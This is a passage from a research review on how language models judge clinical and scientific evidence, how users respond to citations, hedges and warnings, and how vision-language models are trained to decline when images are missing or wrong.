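Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used 8,533 abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. From each abstract, they had GPT-4o produce a question, its answer (yes, no or not enough evidence) and a rating of the evidence quality on a five-level scale. Given only the question, GPT-5 gave the right answer 67.8% of the time but the right quality level only 38.8% of the time.

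GPT-5 was especially bad at identifying gaps in the research. In 1,054 cases the review had found too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and GPT-5 reported this in only 37% of them. In 70% of all the cases where GPT-5 reported too little evidence, the review had reached a conclusion. Some of these apparent errors may come from incorrect labels, because only 86 of the 100 labels that the researchers checked by hand fully matched the abstract.

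The study also covered American Heart Association recommendations, with evidence ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations based on several good trials and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. The better-supported recommendations did get higher ratings, but a doctor who saw "3.7 out of 5" would be unlikely to guess that the recommendation was based on limited data or expert opinion.

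### Reading the grade from a model's activations

Perhaps models detect how strong the evidence is but don't report it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this with 22 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. A program compiled 45,134 short clinical claims from public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade:

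| Source of the graded claims | Claims | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Rank of the trial's automated risk-of-bias score |
| Once-standard practices that a trial later overturned | 395 | Apparent grade before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The panel's published finding |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter grade |

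Each model processed the claims, and a simple classifier called a probe was trained to predict the evidence grade from the model's internal activations. The probe learned from 14,425 claims and then graded 3,093 new ones. In a separate test, the model itself was prompted to rate the evidence for each claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

The probe's median AUROC was 0.718, where 0.5 is guessing. After Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades in the training data, it fell to 0.448.

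When models rated the evidence themselves, the median model chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, while the probe was right 47% of the time. On average, the probe's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than the models' without examples in the prompt and 27 points higher with them. The comparison excludes six models that, without examples, either ignored the answer format or gave nearly every claim the same grade.

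The gap in accuracy makes the probe look better than it is. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded low, so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, more often than the probe. The rank correlation with the official grade is a fairer measure, because giving every claim the same grade can't produce a positive correlation. It was 0.34 for the probe and −0.03 for the stated grades, so the probe recovered some information that the stated grades lacked.

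The task was also difficult for the models because about 96% of the grades depend on how well a single trial was run, which the claim usually doesn't reveal. Even the best Trialstreamer trials count only as moderate, so "high" was always marked wrong for claims from that source. If ten other trials supported the same claim, "high" might have correctly described the research as a whole, but it would still have been marked wrong.

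#### What the probe was reading

Tayebi Arasteh ran several controls to find out what the probe had picked up. The most important one compared the probe with a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences in the claim. The classifier's AUROC was 0.789, higher than the probe's in any of the 22 models. Combining the two was worse than using the classifier alone. After controlling for the classifier's score, the probe's correlation with the grade fell to 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any model.

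The signal was therefore largely in the wording. Length, rare words and hedges such as "may" did not fully explain it, because the probe beat a classifier based on those features by 11 points. But the probe worked best on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and worst on the reasoning models, which would be odd if it were measuring medical understanding.

A probe that detects evidence strength in general should also work on unfamiliar material. The probe scored 0.520, about the same as guessing, when it was trained on two of the three grading systems and tested on the third. On clinical topics left out of its training, its median score was 0.580, and scores ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.0 for cardiovascular disease. The perfect scores came on topics whose claims were mostly from one source, so the probe could succeed by recognising that source.

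The last control tested whether the probe was really detecting truth instead of the evidence grade. The two often differ, since a practice can have strong support and still turn out not to work. On a set of claims balanced so that grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that tracked the grade predicted truth 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The probe was evidently not detecting truth.

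These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the models represent the grade internally but don't report it. The models contain traces of the claim's wording that correlate with its grade. These traces can still be useful, since a probe trained to flag weakly supported claims reached an AUROC of 0.692, but a simple text classifier does about as well and is easier to run. The study tested no frontier models, and Tayebi Arasteh notes that better prompts or a little training might elicit better grades.

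### Grading with the studies in hand

Human reviewers read the trials before grading them, so a fairer test would let the model read them too. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the studies that published reviews had used. Even the best models of the time failed to match the review's conclusion in at least 37% of cases. The models handled uncertain evidence poorly and did not discount studies with design flaws.

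Newer models can judge at least one part of a GRADE rating well. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 Pro carry out each step of five reviews. The model judged risk of bias with 83% accuracy and outperformed humans, though GPT had helped to produce the reference answers. But when it read full articles to decide which to include, it kept only 46% of those that belonged in the reviews. A careful rating based on only half the evidence can still be wrong, for example if the missing trials found no effect.

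Human disagreement also makes a model's ratings hard to score. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ratings from ChatGPT-o3, a panel of reviewers and the original review authors. Agreement among the three on the overall rating was only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). ChatGPT-o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the original authors did (a median of 0.33 against 0.28). If a model's rating differs from the published one, that alone doesn't show which is wrong.

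Some of the disagreement comes from choices that the question leaves open. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) describes an AI tool that Guyatt's group is building to rate certainty, and lists decisions that a human reviewer still has to make. One is the threshold that the benefit has to exceed. Suppose a drug shortens a cold by 1.2 days, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 2.2 days (invented figures). The evidence that it shortens colds at all is fairly precise. But if patients care only about a benefit of at least one day, the same evidence is imprecise and may deserve a lower rating. A model that reports "moderate certainty" should therefore also state which claim the rating applies to.

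Guyatt wants the tool to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its system grades individual studies and links each judgement to the passage behind it. It also reads the trial's registration and protocol, which a reader can use to check whether the researchers changed their plans after seeing the data. Vowels and Cummins say that scientific search tools generally find relevant papers without assessing their quality.

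Even a correct grade can mislead if the evidence concerns other patients. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for checking medical answers, gives the example of an AI answer that recommended a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195. The answer cited a US guideline that excludes people above 190. The statin may well be right for this patient, but the guideline doesn't support it. GRADE reviewers would call this problem indirectness, and the user needs to know about it as much as the grade.

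### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

A question about an experiment has a clearer answer than one about a grade, because the experiment either supports a hypothesis or doesn't. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from about 96,000 biological hypotheses that real studies had tested. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and how genetic variants affect human traits. For each hypothesis, a model sees up to 16 related results and states the probability that a hidden experiment supports it.

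One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The drug reduced the gene's activity in lung cancer cells but increased it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. A different drug had no effect on the gene in the stomach cells, and three other results were unrelated. The model has to decide how much each result matters. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

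#### The Brier score

The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if it isn't, and a lower score is better. A stated probability of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the hypothesis is supported and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't.

The squaring gives a model a reason to state its true probability. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of hypothesis are supported. The table shows the average penalty for different answers, with and without squaring:

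| Stated probability | Squared penalty (Brier score) | Penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a statement has a 70% chance of being true, a model that answers 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Squaring the errors makes 70% the best answer, whereas without squaring the model would do best by claiming certainty. In general, if the true probability is p and the model states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

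#### Good ranking, bad probabilities

Half the hypotheses in the test are supported, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both did worse than that, even though they usually gave supported hypotheses higher probabilities than unsupported ones:

| | Brier score | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
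| Qwen3, before training | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, states a probability | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, reasons first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

The top row shows why calibration alone isn't enough. Always answering 50% is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help a scientist choose which hypothesis to pursue.

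The probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were mostly too low, which may partly reflect realistic base rates. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and about 10% of the gene knockouts harm the cells enough to count. A model that gives most such hypotheses a low probability would do well in a laboratory but badly on a balanced test. Claude Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast on genetic variants, with a score of 0.202, where the source catalogue consists mostly of positive findings. But telling models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so base rates probably don't explain the whole problem.

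A simple correction does much better. Igoe and colleagues used known outcomes to rescale the probabilities, which improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 0.206 and Claude Opus 5's to 0.200. The ranking barely changed, so the useful information was already in the answers, but on the wrong scale. But the correction requires past results from the same field, which a scientist working with a new kind of experiment won't have.

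#### What training achieved

Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 96,000 examples and called the result Ibis0. They trained two versions to write a probability as text, using a reward based on the Brier score, and a third to output a number directly, using a similar scoring rule. All three beat the constant forecast in every field. Reasoning before answering helped the original Qwen3 but not the trained version.

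Some of the test hypotheses had appeared as evidence in the training data, including 53% of those about genetic variants. Removing them changed the Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005, so memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

To see whether the skill carries over to a new field, the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling supported from unsupported hypotheses. It clearly beat the constant forecast only for genes that cancer cells need, where its Brier score was 0.234, compared with 0.254 for drug effects and 0.299 for genetic variants.

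Even the calibration may have carried over only because all three fields had equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses. A model could have learned from two of them that about half of all hypotheses are true, which would mislead it in a field where only one in ten is. A developer who wants reliable probabilities about nutrition research, for example, should therefore expect to need examples from that field.

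### How far one result should move a model

A user may also want to know which piece of evidence the answer depends on. Igoe and colleagues measured this by revealing the results one at a time and recording how the stated probability changed. They expressed each change in log odds, which they call the weight of evidence.

Suppose a result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%. The odds quadruple, from 1:1 to 4:1. A second, equally strong and independent result would quadruple them again, to 16:1, or about 94%. The second result adds only 14 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first, but both have the same weight. The researchers measure this weight in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Each result here has a weight of about 6 decibans, for a total of about 12.

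If a model updates by the right amount, the share of hypotheses that turn out to be supported should rise as much as its probabilities do. All the models overreacted. For Qwen3 without training or reasoning, the justified change was only 0.13 times the change it made, so when it moved from 50% to 80%, the outcomes justified a move to only about 55%. The version of Ibis0 that states a probability directly came closest to the right size, at 0.89, and the frontier models fell in between.

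Part of this overreaction is an artefact, because models that write their answers vary slightly at random, which looks like a response to the latest result. The Ibis0 classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, but its figure was still only 0.41. It also had the best Brier score, so a model can make good forecasts overall while exaggerating the importance of single results.

Reacting strongly to single results also doesn't mean a model learns much overall. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of 1.4 decibans, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. On the drug data, it gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects relative to measurements of the gene in question, judging by the ranking of the biologists who designed the test.

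An AI system could use such measurements to tell a scientist, "Without the skin cell result, I would have said 50% instead of 80%." The software would have to ask the model with and without that result. It would also have to correct for the model's overreaction, or the result would seem more decisive than it is. EDB-Bio gives models tidy summaries of each experiment, so it tests how they handle relevance and statistical strength, but not whether they notice a badly run study.

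The same method can suggest what evidence to get next. For each possible experiment, the researchers' software imagines the results, has Ibis0 update its probability for each result, and picks the experiment that should reduce the uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average (a 50:50 question starts with 1 bit). When the researchers asked a model to choose instead, the best result was 0.062 bits. But Ibis0 both chose the experiments and measured the uncertainty, so this comparison favours its own choices. Belief in the right answer grew only slightly faster with this method than with asking Claude Opus 5 to choose.

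## How do readers respond to disclosures about evidence?

A warning about weak evidence can make users more cautious and still leave them worse off. Trust is an attitude towards an AI system, while reliance is what people do with its answers. Each decision about an answer has one of four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Good decision | Too little reliance |
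| Answer is wrong | Too much reliance | Good decision |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong because the evidence was poor, and users accept 90% of them. A vague warning on every answer lowers acceptance to 60% for right and wrong answers alike. A specific note makes users reject more of the wrong answers only. These numbers are invented:

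| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Vague warning on every answer | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| Specific note on weak evidence | 72 | 8 | 84 |

The vague warning prevents 6 mistakes and causes 24 new ones. A questionnaire about trust might show only that both warnings made people more careful. Experiments that record people's decisions about both right and wrong answers are therefore much more useful than those that measure only reported trust.

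### Citations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded such decisions. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, and some with both or neither. The last column below averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

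| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, although the overall acceptance rate hardly changed (73% without sources and 71% with them). Scores were low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

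Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. Participants rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. Reading the sources probably helped, but more careful people may also open more links. The experiment used real, mostly relevant sources, so it doesn't show how bad citations affect readers.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant citations also raise trust. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got pages picked at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

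People checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. When they checked random, irrelevant citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Such citations therefore seem to raise trust mainly when people don't check them. But people may also check citations because they already distrust the answer.

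A much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. References raised people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references did so as much as valid ones. Both this study and the one by Ding and colleagues show that citations can create unearned trust, but neither measured whether people went on to accept false claims, so they don't show how much harm that trust does.

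### Highlighting and confidence scores

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways to display a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

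| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 83% | 52% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% |

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Scores for reasoning steps lowered the share of answers for which people clicked a link, from 56% to 32%. The detailed display may have felt like a substitute for checking.

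Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the uncertainty figures themselves may have been too poor to help. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, avoided this problem by using biographies in which human annotators had already marked the false statements. They asked 148 IBM employees to read AI-written biographies of little-known people, judge whether a statement about each person was correct, and then rate their trust in the AI. Participants could open a Wikipedia article to check. Each of the five groups saw a different version:

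| Version of the biography | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Highlighting the false parts didn't improve people's judgements, even when the labels were accurate. Their judgements looked worse than with the original text, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in link use. With only about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

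Trust was highest when the false parts were removed or made vague. Readers' judgements were also significantly better than with the orange highlights, but not significantly better than with the original text. But these two versions contained fewer false statements, so their results don't show that people handle warnings well. Real software would also hide some true statements by mistake.

The vague version also isn't a disclosure, because it might change "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s" without telling the reader that the details were doubtful. The "[..]" at least shows that something is missing, but not why.

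### Uncertainty in words

The wording of a hedge can affect how people respond to it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. According to Do and Geyer, the first-person hedge also improved people's judgements about the correct answer. This is some of the better evidence for expressing uncertainty in words, though users can't learn from either phrase what is wrong with the evidence behind an answer.

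A hedge could also help by prompting people to check the source. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers whose citation matched and 16% of those whose citation was unrelated. But the study had only six participants, and it broke down acceptance by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was right.

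Li and Aral found that coloured highlights had the opposite effect on checking, as people clicked less and spent less time on the results. The highlights also lowered trust, even when green marks for the AI's confidence appeared alongside orange marks for its doubt. A sentence may prompt checking better than colour does, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

In real conversations, hedges seem to have a small effect at most. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify how users replied in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. After a hedged answer, the odds that the user asked for support instead of moving on were about 10% higher, and the odds that the user disputed the answer were about 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for support more often after hedged answers and disputed them less often.

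These are correlations, and a model may hedge most in answers that users would have questioned anyway. The records also don't show whether users checked the answers elsewhere, and asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" isn't an independent check because the same system replies.

Users often had little to check. Answers referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the relevant exchanges but included a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the detected references that the researchers checked by hand were genuine. The second could be too low if the released records lost some links. The gap would still be large after correcting for both.

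### Do people check health advice?

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about where they look for health information. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 12 said they had cross-checked what they learned and 30 said they had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

The low rate of checking may be less worrying than it looks, because people who don't intend to follow advice have less reason to check it. The survey didn't establish whether the advice was right, so it can't show how many people relied on the chatbot too much. It included only 63 chatbot users, so the true rate of cross-checking among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%.

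### Labels on news and policy messages

Labels that name the author of a text can change how accurate it seems without changing how persuasive it is. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults rated a news article as less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasion among 1,601 Americans who read a message about a public policy, whether they were told that an expert AI wrote it, told that a human policy expert wrote it, or given no label.

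These labels give readers only a category of author. "Low-certainty evidence" on a health claim, or "an official who attended the meeting" in a news story, would give them some information about the grounds for the claim. Readers might respond more strongly to that information, so their response to author labels is a poor guide to how well evidence grades and source descriptions work.

Warnings on disputed posts are a closer comparison. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research in which such warnings modestly lowered readers' belief in the posts and willingness to share them. The size of the effect depended on the warning's wording and on whether readers trusted its source. Warnings can also make people doubt true information, which is the same mistake as rejecting a correct answer from an AI system.

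### When unmarked content looks verified

If only some posts have a warning, readers may assume that the others passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with labels on AI-generated images. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claims in social media posts were true. Both true and false claims appeared with AI-generated images and with real photos.

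The labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images, but only slightly. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photos, most of which had no label.

Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when they saw labels. Under the researchers' statistical model, a person shown a random true claim and a random false one would pick the true one about 63% of the time without labels and about 61% with them. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it gives no support to the hope that labels make people think harder about every post.

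People apparently took a label saying that an image was AI-generated to mean that the claim it illustrated was false. An AI system that detects a watermark should therefore address the claim separately, for example by adding "The flood may still have happened" after "An AI tool made this picture."

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works. If the same is true of AI answers, publishing how many defects a model misses won't be enough to stop users from assuming that an answer without a warning has been approved. Developers could try putting a visible "not checked" mark on answers whose evidence nobody has assessed, but they would need to test whether it helps or users ignore it.

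### Do people start to ignore warnings?

The evidence on warning fatigue is much weaker. Chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes, and people still accept many wrong answers. This may be because people no longer notice the warning. But the warning is the same on right and wrong answers, so it wouldn't help people tell them apart even if they read it every time.

The experiments on AI answers described here were also too short to show whether frequent needless warnings make people less likely to act on a serious one. Most gave each person between four and ten questions, while a regular chatbot user may see hundreds of warnings in a year. A proper test would give some people many needless warnings over several weeks and others very few, then measure how many in each group act on a serious one.

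If one needless note lowered the chance of heeding a later warning from 50% to 49.9%, as in an earlier example, researchers would need almost 4 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 100 needless notes lowered the chance to 40%, fewer than 400 people per group would be enough. A study of fatigue is therefore practical only if it shows each participant many notes.

### Naming the defect and the next step

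People seem less likely to accept a wrong answer when they can see a specific problem in it. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation but only 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. One answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that showed a much smaller share. One participant worked out that the share was closer to half. Only three answers in the experiment had such contradictions, so their topics may explain part of the difference.

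Research on social media has found similar results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a Twitter study in which warning labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, but labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction.

There is less evidence on where to place sources. People opened sources for 25% of answers that also had an explanation and 28% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources above the explanation so that more people notice them, but didn't test this.

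None of these experiments tested a disclosure that names the defect and asks for better evidence, as OpenAI recommends for a blurry photo of a pill bottle. Researchers could give people a mix of clear and blurred labels and compare no note, "I'm not sure", "the label is blurred", and "the label is blurred, so please take another photo". They should count how many people take the second photo and how many end up with the right medicine.

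## How can models be trained to report the state of their evidence?

Developers train vision-language models on huge numbers of pictures, each with a question and a correct answer. Almost all of these pictures show what the question asks about, so a model can finish training without ever being rewarded for replying that a picture is missing, unrelated or too blurred to read.

### Why ordinary training doesn't teach it

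*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes the problem mathematically. For each training example, the model receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The penalty is 0 when that probability is 100%, 1 bit when it is 50%, and about 3.3 bits when it is 10%.

Suppose the training data include photos of bananas, of which 90% are yellow and 10% green, and the question is always what colour the banana is. A model that uses the photo can get the penalty down to 0. A model that ignores the photo does best by giving yellow 90% every time, for an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. Now suppose the question is the total on a receipt, and 1,000 totals are equally common. These figures are invented:

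| Question | Lowest average penalty without the image | With the image | Information the image adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the banana? | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| What is the total on the receipt? | 9.97 bits | 0 | 9.97 bits |

The last column is the information that the image adds once the question is known. In symbols,

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. Each H is the lowest average penalty that any model could reach with the inputs after the bar. The researchers prove that this difference is also the full cost of ignoring images. Training therefore pushes a model hard to read receipts, but hardly at all to look at bananas.

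Many test questions are more like the bananas. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,751 questions from ten fields with and without the images. These are the average results for four of the fields:

| Field | Right without the image | Right with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 41% | 43% |
| Microscope images | 57% | 60% |
| Chest X-rays | 31% | 67% |
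| Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |

Accuracy doesn't measure information in bits, and the first two rows come from multiple-choice tests, where some correct answers are lucky guesses. But a model trained on such exam questions would still gain little by learning to read the pictures.

If every training example has the right picture, the penalty doesn't depend on how the model responds when the picture is missing or unrelated. The researchers assume that the model then answers as if it had the most likely picture for that question. People tend to photograph and store things worth noticing, so the scan most likely to accompany a medical question shows a disease. This would explain why so many of the medical mirages in *MIRAGE* were alarming diagnoses.

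Ordinary fine-tuning can make the problem worse. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on questions paired only with their correct images. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own clean, well-lit product photos could therefore remove much of the model's ability to detect that a photo is wrong.

### Adding the missing cases

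TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence) is a training method with two stages. In the first, the model gets a question with five candidate images: the correct one, a different image from the same field, one from another field, and the correct images for two other questions. The software scores how well each image fits the question, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and penalises the model more the smaller the correct image's share is. A model that ignores the images gives each a fifth and receives a penalty of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If the correct image gets 80%, the penalty is 0.3 bits.

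The paper proves that a contrast of this kind rules out models that ignore the image, but the proof covers a different version, which scores each image by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. When the researchers trained a model with that version, the mirage rate stayed near its original level, so the proof doesn't explain how well the method works in practice.

In the second stage, the model gets each of 3,000 questions four times. One time, the question comes with the correct image, and the model is trained to answer. The other three times, it comes with a black image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field, and the model is trained to decline. When the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a black image and asked where the colon is most prominent, it placed it in the upper right. After training, it replied, "I can't answer this question from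 this image because it is blank."

### Fewer mirages, more false abstention

The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and trained three of them more than once, for 15 versions in all. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions, again with one correct image and three invalid ones. GPT-5.5 graded the replies using captions of the images. Mirage rates fell in all 15 versions. They ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before TIDE and from 2.9% to 18.1% after it.

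The remaining mirages occurred mostly with wrong images from the right field. On average over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% for black images and from 24% to 3.5% for images from another field, but only from 38% to 24% for images from the same field. A hospital that attaches the wrong patient's chest X-ray would therefore still often get a confident answer.

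The trained models also declined more good images, and the size of this effect varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random starting point:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages on invalid images | False abstention on correct images | Right answers on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Run 1 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Run 2 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
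| Run 3 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Run 4 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, came from a run of another model, InternVL3-8B, that declined 44% of correct images.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often images are actually missing or wrong. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests have an invalid image, in the same mix as in the test. With the rates above, the results would be:

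| | Mirages (of 100 invalid images) | Good images declined (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 257 |
| Run 1 | 14 | 347 |
| Run 3 | 6 | 2,475 |

Run 1 prevents 31 mirages but declines 90 more good images, which seems well worth it for medical scans. Run 3 prevents only about 9 more mirages than run 1, but more than 2,000 additional users would hear that their good image can't support an answer.

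Developers can adjust this balance after training. Both trained refusals begin with the same word fragment, so lowering that fragment's score makes the model decline less often. On a separate set of questions, this cut false abstention in run 3 from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the researchers also tried the method on MMStar, a separate benchmark. The mirage rate there fell from 38% to 5%, with almost no change in accuracy. The true mirage rates are probably lower than reported, because human checkers often disagreed when GPT-5.5 classed a reply as a mirage. The experiments didn't include any large commercial models. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, bigger models produced fewer mirages before training, but the 72-billion-parameter version still produced them 28% of the time.

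A prompt can also reduce mirages, but it makes the model decline more good images. When told only to abstain if necessary, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages 7% of the time but declined 38% of good images. When told to judge first whether the image supported the question, it produced almost no mirages but declined 71% of good images.

Training also reduced the effect of strict instructions. An instruction to answer directly, without explanation, doubled the original model's mirage rate from 45% to 90%, but raised the rate in run 1 only from 14% to 16%. This is encouraging for software that requires a bare number, the setting in which GPT-5.2 did so badly on missing charts.

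### Which examples mattered

To find out why the method works, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with some types of example left out. These runs used only the second stage:

| Training examples | Mirages: black image | Mirages: same field | Mirages: other field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
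| Correct and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

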